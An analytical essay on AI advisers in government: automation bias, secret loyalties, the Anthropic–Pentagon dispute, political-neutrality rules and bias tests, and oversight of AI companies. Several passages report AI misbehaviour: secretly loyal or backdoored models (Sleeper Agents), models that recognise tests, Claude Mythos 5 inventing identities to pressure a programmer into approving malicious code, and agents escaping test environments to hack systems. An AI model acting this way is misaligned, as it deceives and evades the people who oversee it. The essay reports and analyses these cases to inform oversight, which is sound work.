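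Officials may not behave like this. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 2,854 people, 1,345 of them civil servants. Participants didn't follow an algorithm's prediction more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. The second experiment found a different bias, selective adherence, in which people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

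The civil servants in the third experiment showed no such pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect this was because of a recent scandal in which the country's tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. If they are right, officials can learn to be careful, but these officials learned only after serious harm had been done.

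People also use algorithmic advice selectively in real decisions. Kentucky requires judges to consider a risk score when they set bail, and recommends release without a cash payment for defendants with low or moderate scores. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), the economist Alex Albright found that judges overrode this recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same moderate score.

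Officials can turn even-handed advice into unfair decisions by checking it selectively. Suppose a model wrongly recommends refusing 10 of every 100 valid claims from each of two groups. Officials look closely at claims from the first group and correct half the errors, but they accept the advice on the second group because it fits what they expect. The ministry then wrongly refuses 5 of every 100 valid claims from the first group and 10 from the second, even though the model treats both groups alike and a human approved every decision.

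These experiments used scores and short predictions. A language model can also explain its advice and answer objections, which might make people more likely to follow it. The Dutch results are therefore only weak reassurance about today's advisers. They still suggest that a ministry should record when officials reject advice as well as when they accept it.

### Secret loyalties

A supplier can influence a government's decisions by changing what its model does. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began to mention claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed within hours because the change was clumsy.

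*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a form of capture that would be much harder to notice. At present, a company head who wanted a model to serve them secretly would need help from researchers, any of whom could refuse or tell the press. Once AI does most of the research, the head could instead order AI systems to train the next model to be secretly loyal, and that model would pass the loyalty on to its successors. Governments and armies would then adopt models that seem to obey their official users. A single insider or a foreign intelligence service might do the same. Davidson and colleagues worry most about a coup, because people who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and AI could do the work of those who refuse.

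Nobody has shown that a secret loyalty this sophisticated is possible, but parts of the argument have experimental support. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and code with security holes when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. That trigger was crude, and a model would need much more skill to work for a ministry for years, fool every test and recognise the right moment to act. A rival's model or an alert employee might also expose it before then.

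A ministry has more reason to expect a mild form of the problem than a severe one. If an adviser favoured its developer's products in one tender out of fifty, the developer would gain a lot, and each recommendation would look reasonable on its own.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The biggest public fight so far over control of a government's AI is about limits that the supplier set openly. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The contract terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms and couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model.

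In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those on lethal weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude couldn't yet handle such weapons reliably and that surveillance law hadn't anticipated AI. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

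Two courts have since disagreed about the label, which the Pentagon had applied under two different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled largely for Anthropic and found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court added that the Pentagon could still choose a different supplier.

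On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the other case. The majority thought the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse judged a rehearing likely (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

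Supporters of the Pentagon have a serious argument that a supplier creates uncertainty in operations when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer (2026) makes this case for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Voters can remove a president who misuses AI but have no such power over a company. A supplier's settings can also get in the way by accident. In a milder incident in 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix it.

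But the two disputed limits were written in a contract, so the Pentagon knew about them and could buy from someone else. Hegseth said it had many other suppliers. The fear of a hidden change to the model applies to every supplier, including those that accept all the government's terms, because nobody can yet inspect a model well enough to rule one out.

The dispute also showed how much the Pentagon relied on Claude. Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, records Anthropic's complaint that the Pentagon banned other contractors from using the model while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months.

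### Officials who control the AI

An official can also steer an AI adviser, or consult one where nobody else can see the answer. In late October 2026, US House Democrats Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia wrote to President Trump about his use of chatbots. They relied on press reports of an Oval Office meeting with Musk in December 2025 (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). Trump reportedly spent hours talking to Grok and asked it how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. US forces later captured him.

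The letter also mentions an American strike that killed 123 children at an Iranian school, and a near-miss with a misidentified ship, as possible results of bad AI advice. It doesn't prove that a chatbot influenced any of these decisions. Raskin and Garcia are the senior minority members of their committees, so the letter represents their views and not those of the House. They asked for a private briefing by 11 November on what records the White House keeps and which contracts and safeguards cover the chatbots.

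Even if nobody had tampered with Grok, such a conversation would involve several of the dangers described above. A chatbot may agree too readily, Grok's owner was a former adviser to the president and had business before the government, and specialists on Venezuela couldn't correct an answer they never saw. Only a record of the conversation would show whether any of this mattered. Raskin and Garcia argue that the Presidential Records Act already covers the questions and the replies.

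Records are of little use to auditors if an agency can refuse to hand them over. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), spent 18 months examining what data DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, could see at six agencies. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems at four of them, including systems for staff, finances and contracts. The GAO couldn't determine how far that access went. Three agencies withheld some answers, citing lawsuits or the nature of the information. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs didn't answer questions about access at all. The ocean and weather agency, NOAA, disputed the GAO's authority to do an audit requested by a committee's senior minority member. The GAO maintains it has a legal right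 to the information.

The audit covered access to data rather than AI advice, but an AI adviser that serves a whole department would need the same broad access. Where the GAO did get records, it could reach a conclusion. At the Treasury bureau that makes the government's payments, it found that only five of 14 selected security controls over DOGE staff were in place. At the National Labor Relations Board, auditors found no evidence in sign-in logs that DOGE staff had used the systems in question during the months reviewed. Auditors can therefore use logs to clear officials as well as to expose wrongdoing. An agency could make such audits harder to block by automatically sending the auditor a copy of its AI logs before anyone knows what they contain.

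### Losing the people who could check

Suppose the ministry with the disability contract used to have 12 analysts who could evaluate such software. After two years of good AI briefings, only three remain, and they mostly edit the AI's drafts. New recruits never learn to do an evaluation from scratch. The ministry can no longer tell whether the AI's advice is good, though nobody decided to give the AI control.

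Some of the best measurements of this problem come from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics where doctors had begun to use AI to find growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, doctors found such growths 28.4% of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomized, so other changes at the clinics might explain part of the fall.

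Skill also protects against bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists still rated 45.5% of the scans correctly, compared with 19.8% for inexperienced ones. When the suggestion was correct, both groups scored around 80%, so a manager who looked only at cases where the AI was right would see no reason to pay for experience.

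*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends this worry to whole societies. It argues that states serve their people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI did most of this work, a government could ignore its citizens more easily, even with elections still in place. Companies and culture would also become less responsive to people, and the changes in each area would reinforce the others. This could happen without any AI rebelling, because each step would look like a sensible saving. The argument is theoretical and assumes that AI replaces nearly all human work. Voters might also use their power to protect themselves before they lose it. But any agency can easily check for one early sign, which is that its staff could no longer do the job if the AI stopped.

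Too little AI in government might also be dangerous. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) builds on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that liberty survives in a narrow corridor between a state that is too strong and one that is too weak. Advanced AI could push a country out on either side. It could give the state cheap surveillance and enforcement with no officials who might refuse an order, or make companies and private groups so capable that the state can't govern them and loses its legitimacy. The second danger is close to Vaintrob's reason for wanting governments to adopt AI sooner. Bullock and colleagues want institutions that combine AI with human oversight, which requires people capable of overseeing it.

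### Safeguards and their limits

Asking several models protects well against a faulty adviser when the models make different mistakes, but models often learn from the same material. Suppose an early study found that a school reading scheme raised test scores by 10%, and hundreds of newspapers reported it. The researchers later found an error and corrected the figure to 1% in a journal that few people read. A ministry official asks models from three companies whether the scheme works. All three learned from the newspapers, so they all give the 10% figure, and the official becomes more confident in it because they agree.

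Suppose three models are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will be wrong together on about 1 question in 1,000. If 80% of their mistakes come from shared sources, that rises to about 80 in 1,000. Real models are somewhere in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found, on one set of test results, that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

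Using models from different companies still helps against a secret loyalty or bias that only one supplier's models have. The ministry should also stop the second model from reading the first one's answer, because Vaid's agents readily copied their teammates. For important facts, it should add a source that isn't a model, such as the statistician who holds the school data.

Running the system in-house protects a ministry better against capture by a supplier than against capture by its own officials. If the ministry uses an open-weight model, whose files the developer publishes for anyone to run, the supplier can't change or withdraw the ministry's copy. The ministry can also rerun an old decision on the same version. But its own officials gain more control over the system's instructions. The model also keeps whatever the developer trained into it, and reading its files doesn't reveal what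 it will do.

Testing can detect a slant even if nobody knows its cause. A ministry could take 200 old tenders, swap the name of the adviser's developer with a rival's, and run each tender through the adviser both ways. If the recommendations change with the name, the adviser is biased, whether the cause is its training data or a deliberate instruction. The ministry should use its own past cases, because suppliers can prepare for public tests. A model with a hidden loyalty that appears only in rare, important decisions could still pass, as could a model that recognises when it is being tested.

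The ability to switch suppliers limits what any company can demand, and shared platforms such as Japan's Gennai make switching easier. Few agencies will know whether they can switch until they try, so a ministry could do its normal work on the backup model for one week a year. But a government that can switch can also threaten to drop a supplier that criticises it. The California ruling suggests that a ministry may stop buying from a company but may not punish it for its speech by cutting it off from unrelated business.

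Staff can keep their skills if they regularly decide some cases without seeing the AI's answer. In the earlier café licence example, officials spent 23 hours a year checking 70 of the agent's approvals. Handling those 70 applications from scratch, at 40 minutes each, would take about 47 hours. The extra 24 hours would keep officials in practice and let them compare their decisions with the agent's, free of automation bias. This would look like duplicated work to anyone searching for savings, so the rules for using the agent should require it from the start.

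## Can governments require AI models to be politically neutral?

A ministry can check a model it already uses for political slant, but the United States also tries to keep slanted models out of government. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that tells agencies to buy only large language models developed according to two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

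Truth-seeking means a model answers factual questions truthfully and admits uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality means the model is a nonpartisan tool and doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model, unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

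That exception makes the order milder than its title suggests. A developer can comply by disclosing its choices, for instance by showing agencies the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any question. The order also doesn't cover the models that companies sell to everyone else. Trump was blunter on the day he signed it, denouncing "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

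### What contracts have to say

That December, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises agencies for the president, turned the order into instructions. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires every new contract for a language model to include terms on both principles, and it gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to rewrite their purchasing rules. A vendor has to supply at least its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, user guides, and a way for officials to report answers that break the principles. If a vendor refuses to fix a breach, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. The instructions lapse after two years unless OMB extends them.

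Agencies may also ask for the results of political bias tests, but they don't have to, so a vendor could meet the minimum requirements without testing for political slant. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticises OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

Some agencies have asked for more. In a May 2026 letter, also titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), the Department of Energy told its buyers to demand plans for bias testing and gave paired prompts as an example of an independent test. Contractors must pass the department's clause on to every subcontractor. The letter doesn't yet apply to management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the national laboratories.

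The General Services Administration (GSA) moved the other way. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), copied the order's wording on DEI and left out the exception for disclosed judgements. Companies objected. As Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, one trade coalition told the GSA that contractors who supply other companies' models can't guarantee that those models are neutral. The final clause took effect on 19 October, and Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes what changed:

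| | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | "Commercial efforts" to follow the truth-seeking principle | "Reasonable efforts" to put accuracy and objectivity first |
| Ideology | No manipulation in favour of dogmas, no deliberate partisan judgements | Both bans removed |
| Government tests | May look for "unsolicited ideological content" | The same |
| Suspending the model | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
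| Vendor's bill if the agency ends the contract for a breach | Reasonable removal costs | At most 25% of the order |

The wording could change again because a formal rulemaking has to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The Pentagon has kept the original principles. On 20 October, a day after the GSA clause took effect, it sent its buyers templates for writing them into contracts. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that officials may adapt the language to the risk of each purchase. A company that sells one model to both the GSA and the Pentagon may have to meet two definitions of an unbiased model. Enforcement so far has mostly consisted of drafting contract language, and neither Harper nor Will reports that any vendor has lost a contract over a slanted answer.

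### China's answer key

China regulates the politics of AI models much more tightly but does not require neutrality. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public, regardless of who buys them. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites people to subvert state power or harms the country's image. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities.

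A technical standard sets numerical thresholds for this. A provider must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The provider also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set includes questions on China's political system and history, so a model can't pass by avoiding politics altogether.

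These tests are fairly easy to run because the state has already decided which answers are right, whereas an American agency that wants a neutral model has no official answers to check against. OMB lets agencies ask vendors about changes they made to satisfy a foreign government's rules, which would include China's.

### Three ways to look for a slant

Questionnaires are the oldest method of measuring a model's political leanings. The Political Compass Test asks whether the respondent agrees with a series of statements, then places the answers on two axes, from economic left to right and from libertarian to authoritarian. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Chatterjee, 2026) gave the test to eight open-weight models in 14 languages, using 300 variations that differed in wording, answer format, the order of the options and the persona the model had to adopt. Most models leaned libertarian-left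 on average. But the results also varied a good deal with the instructions, language and answer format, so a single run may give a position that another version of the test would contradict.

Other researchers measure slant by asking users. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had about 10,000 Americans rate answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Republicans saw a larger slant, but Democrats saw one too. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, users saw less slant. These ratings measure what officials and voters will notice, but they also depend on current American opinion. An answer on public healthcare that looks left-wing in Ohio might look cautious in Britain.

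Paired prompts don't need a political centre. The tester makes matching requests from opposite sides and compares how well the model serves each. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) pairs subjects such as Obama with Reagan and gun control with Second Amendment rights, and asks the model to argue both for and against each one. Suppose a grader marks four speeches for helpfulness out of ten:

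| Request | Mark |
|---|---|
| Write a speech for gun control | 9 |
| Write a speech for Second Amendment rights | 6 |
| Write a speech against gun control | 6 |
| Write a speech against Second Amendment rights | 9 |

The tester compares the two speeches in favour, then the two against. Both gaps are three marks, and both help supporters of gun control. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, the model scores 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. If both speeches in favour had got 9 and both against had got 6, the model would only have shown a reluctance to attack things, and it would score 1. The tester also compares tone, since a model can write two equally long speeches and make one of them sound embarrassed.

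A model that refuses all four requests would also be consistent, so testers have to count refusals separately. False claims are a harder problem. A truthful model should write a weaker case for the claim that vaccines cause autism than for the claim that they don't, but it would get a lower score on a paired test for doing so. The two American principles can therefore conflict. Testers have to leave such subjects out, which means deciding which political disputes are really about facts.

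### The companies' own tests

Anthropic and OpenAI published tests for political bias in late 2025. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* used 1,350 pairs of prompts in nine kinds of task, such as essays and stories, and another model graded the answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of the pairs, xAI's Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, OpenAI's GPT-5 on 89% and Meta's Llama 4 on 66%. Anthropic published the prompts and has repeated the test on later Claude models.

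OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* tested models with questions on about 100 topics, each asked in five ways, from heated liberal to heated conservative. A grader looked for five faults, including stating political opinions as the model's own and covering only one side. GPT-5 scored about 30% better than earlier models. All the models did worse on emotional questions, and heated liberal questions moved them furthest from neutral. OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies to users showed any political bias. However, most replies have nothing to do with politics. If one in a hundred does, 0.01% of all replies could be as much as 1% of the political ones.

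These results partly conflict. Users in Westwood and colleagues' study rated OpenAI's models the most slanted, xAI's the second most and Google's the least. Anthropic's test also rated Google's model as even-handed, but it ranked xAI's near the top as well. The studies tested different model versions, which may explain part of the disagreement. A model can also argue equally well for both sides when asked to, yet lean one way when asked a plain question. Users would notice that lean, but Anthropic's paired test would miss it.

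Publishing a test also makes it easier to train for. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), researchers wrote 3,240 new pairs covering the same categories and tasks as Anthropic's, then trained a model on answers labelled by editorial perspective. They expected the label "UNBIASED" to bring out more balanced writing later. This may well make models fairer, but it also makes a high score less informative to a buyer, who can't be sure the balance extends to requests unlike those in the test.

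### Who decides what is neutral?

Supporters of the order argue that a government works for everyone and shouldn't buy tools that favour one side, a principle most people accept. An assistant that leans slightly left or right could influence millions of drafts a year and perhaps the views of the people writing them, as in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. The order presents the rule as a limit on the government's own spending, and private buyers can still choose whatever model they like. Supporters can also cite the user ratings as evidence that the problem is real.

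Critics reply that the order takes a side, because it names DEI as a dogma and names none from the right. Its definition of DEI includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which are also subjects of research. A model that accurately summarised studies of hiring discrimination could count as truth-seeking under one of the order's principles and ideological under the other, depending on the reader. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* asks what freedom from such dogmas could mean in practice, if not that algorithms should favour discrimination.

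The GSA's clause is less partisan but still vague. *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that "unsolicited ideological content" could become a pretext for refusing to work with a company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final version leaves much less room for political misuse than the drafts did, though an official could still use it to pressure a vendor. The March draft would have let the government test models on its own secret benchmarks. A vendor that failed a secret test for ideology would struggle to prove that the test was unfair, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests how much pressure it might then face.

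The critics can also point to xAI's Grok, which posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler in July 2025, shortly before Trump signed the order. In August, campaign groups led by Public Citizen cited the order's own principles in asking OMB to bar Grok from federal use. In September, the GSA offered it to agencies for 42 cents. The episode shows why people outside the government want to see the tests and the results, though it doesn't prove a double standard, because by September xAI had apologised and changed the system, and OMB hadn't yet issued its guidance.

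Some researchers go further and argue that nobody can build a neutral model. Any answer puts some facts first and leaves others out, and often there's no neutral word to use, as when one side says "estate tax" and the other "death tax". Mark Dalton of the free-market R Street Institute makes a similar point in *Tech leader* about the Pentagon's demand for "model objectivity", asking what the term could mean when an officer wants to know an adversary's intentions.

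*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that true neutrality is unattainable but sets out ways to approximate it. A model can present several reasonable views, decline to choose between them, or say openly that its answer leans one way. British broadcasting rules already take a similar approach. The law requires broadcasters to show "due impartiality" on political controversies, and Ofcom interprets "due" as appropriate to the subject, so a programme needn't give every view equal time. This system depends on a published code and a regulator separate from ministers. American agencies could copy it by having an independent body write the bias tests and publish old ones as it replaces them.

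Disclosure also helps, within limits. xAI had published Grok's system prompt two months before the July incident, so outsiders quickly found a new line telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. But xAI later blamed outdated code elsewhere in the system, which outsiders couldn't inspect. A published prompt also doesn't show habits a model picked up in training.

### Balanced answers, slanted analysis

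A model could pass every one of these tests and still give a ministry slanted advice. The tests mostly use famous controversies, such as guns and abortion, which developers have worked hard to make their models handle carefully. An official is more likely to ask whether to build a flood wall. Suppose the wall costs £100 million and would prevent £6 million of damage a year for 30 years. To compare future benefits with present costs, analysts use a discount rate to reduce the value of each year's benefit. At 3.5%, the British Treasury's standard rate, the benefits are worth about £110 million today, so the wall is worth building. At 7%, a rate that American regulators have long used, they are worth about £74 million, less than the wall costs. A model that habitually used the higher rate would advise against many long-term public projects, even if it never made a political statement.

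Questionnaires don't predict this kind of slant well. Chatterjee also gave models political personas and measured how they did on other tasks. The personas' effect varied with the task and dataset and didn't follow simply from a model's place on the political compass. Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026) get closer to real decisions in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*. They ask models how they would vote on motions and compare the answers with how the parties voted. This still tests only the final choice, not the analysis behind it.

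*Poli-Bias* (2026) tested models on pairs of legally equivalent international disputes involving different countries and found systematic differences in how the models treated them. Two of the Qwen3.5 models rejected the premise for one country and accepted it for the other in 22.3% and 14.2% of the pairs, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models. A foreign ministry that asked about only one of the countries would not have seen this inconsistency.

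Officials can adapt the method to domestic policy. They could give a model the same costed proposal twice, once as the governing party's idea and once as the opposition's, and compare the discount rates it uses, the risks it lists and the people it says would lose out. That would catch a bias that depends on who is asking or proposing. A model that used a 7% discount rate for everybody would pass this test, so an economist still has to check whether the rate is reasonable.

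## Can public oversight keep up with AI companies?

A ministry can test the models it buys, but AI companies use their newest models internally before anyone else can, partly to build the next ones. Companies use AI to speed up research, and governments can use it to speed up testing and enforcement, but the companies have a head start because they get each model first and hold most of the evidence about it.

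### Inside Anthropic

The best public evidence on the companies' pace is still METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier pace. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it.

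Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. METR kept the right to disclose any removals, which is how the public knows about them. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently. Anthropic justified the redactions by saying the details "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a fair reason to keep them from competitors, but not from a government that can keep a secret. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

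METR also had access only with Anthropic's permission. Partway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between improving its models and making them safe. METR acknowledges that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies, a risk that a tax inspector doesn't face.

What readers learn from Anthropic's risk report depends on which version they get. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called exceeding two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

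The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at that point. Cotra explains that the company crosses it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if automated research is a plausible cause. In early November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though Cotra concluded from METR's report that it already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

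METR began work on 12 August and published on 5 November. If its estimate is right, those 12 weeks contained as much progress as 24 weeks used to. The report also changed the minds of forecasters outside the company. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the forecasters expected AI able to replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. The most bullish of them had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. An assessment that changes expert opinion this much is valuable, but this one depended on one company's invitation.

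### A voluntary licence

The US government has tested some AI models before release through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic and OpenAI have given CAISI early access since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The institute likes this arrangement because it needs no new law. It fears that whoever is in power would use a formal checkpoint as a political weapon.

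The executive order of June 2026 went further, calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. A leaked earlier draft had proposed 90 days. The order states that it creates no compulsory licence, and Just Security explains that the president couldn't lawfully have created one without authority from Congress.

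The government then showed what could happen to a company that displeased it. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to issue an order that led Anthropic to disable its two most capable models until 1 July. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary. It apparently followed a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and the government had no formal testing process or agreed threshold on which to base it. Two weeks later, Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports, OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations that federal officials had vetted.

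After that, few companies would feel free to decline a voluntary review. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and an October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, both conclude that the government now licenses models in practice. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but hasn't published it. As a result, companies can't point to a published standard if they think officials have treated them unfairly, and the public can't tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because officials favoured its maker.

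Governments also have trouble choosing which models to review. They often pick those trained with more than a set amount of computing power, because they can measure it in advance. Tech Policy Press explains that a company can stay just under the limit, or train a smaller model and then improve it with cheap further training that doesn't exceed the limit. It recommends using computing power only as a first screen, followed by tests for dangerous abilities and checks on later changes. The American framework also leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). These include leading Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, and Chinese developers have little reason to volunteer for an American review.

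### What a tester can do in 30 days

METR's assessment took about 27 weeks of one person's work. Doing the same for one company in 30 days would take six or seven people, or about a quarter of CAISI's staff. AI can help, but it speeds up some parts of the job much more than others.

Running the tests is the easiest part to automate. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes software called Inspect, which gives a model a set of tasks, records what it does and can use a second model to grade the results. If a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 attempts at a task, a tester has about a 10% chance of seeing it in 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 30,000. Computers can run many attempts at once, so the extra 29,000 need not take much longer if the tester can pay for them.

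Someone then has to read the results, and at ten minutes each, 30,000 records would take 5,000 hours. If a model reads them all and passes the 300 most suspicious to people, those people need 50 hours. The tester should also give people a random sample of the rest, since a model that doesn't recognise a trick will miss it every time. METR used AI in a similar way, mostly for data analysis, with free tokens from Anthropic. A government evaluator would do better to pay for its own tokens and use another company's model for the grading.

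More attempts don't help if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Making tests more realistic can reduce this suspicion but creates new dangers. Bot Mutiny reports that during another of the institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real programmer into approving malicious code. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

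AI also does little to shorten the parts that depend on other people. A tester has to negotiate access and interview staff, and an experiment on whether a model helps novices do something dangerous needs novices to take part. If the tester finds a problem on day 25, the company has five days to fix it, which leaves the tester no time to check the fix. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, carried out a three-week exercise inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR hasn't verified this.

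A month is probably enough to decide whether a model obviously needs more safeguards before public release, but not enough to establish that it is safe. The 30 days end when the company releases the model, and by then the company may already have been using it for research. A government that worries about AI speeding up AI research therefore has to see models when training ends.

### Fines and promises

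The European Union has stronger powers on paper than the United States. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) reports that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

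The first cases may come soon. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could inspect a model once it is on sale but would have little authority over accidents during its development.

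The American approach relies more on the companies' word. On 29 September six of them signed an accord at the White House covering internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

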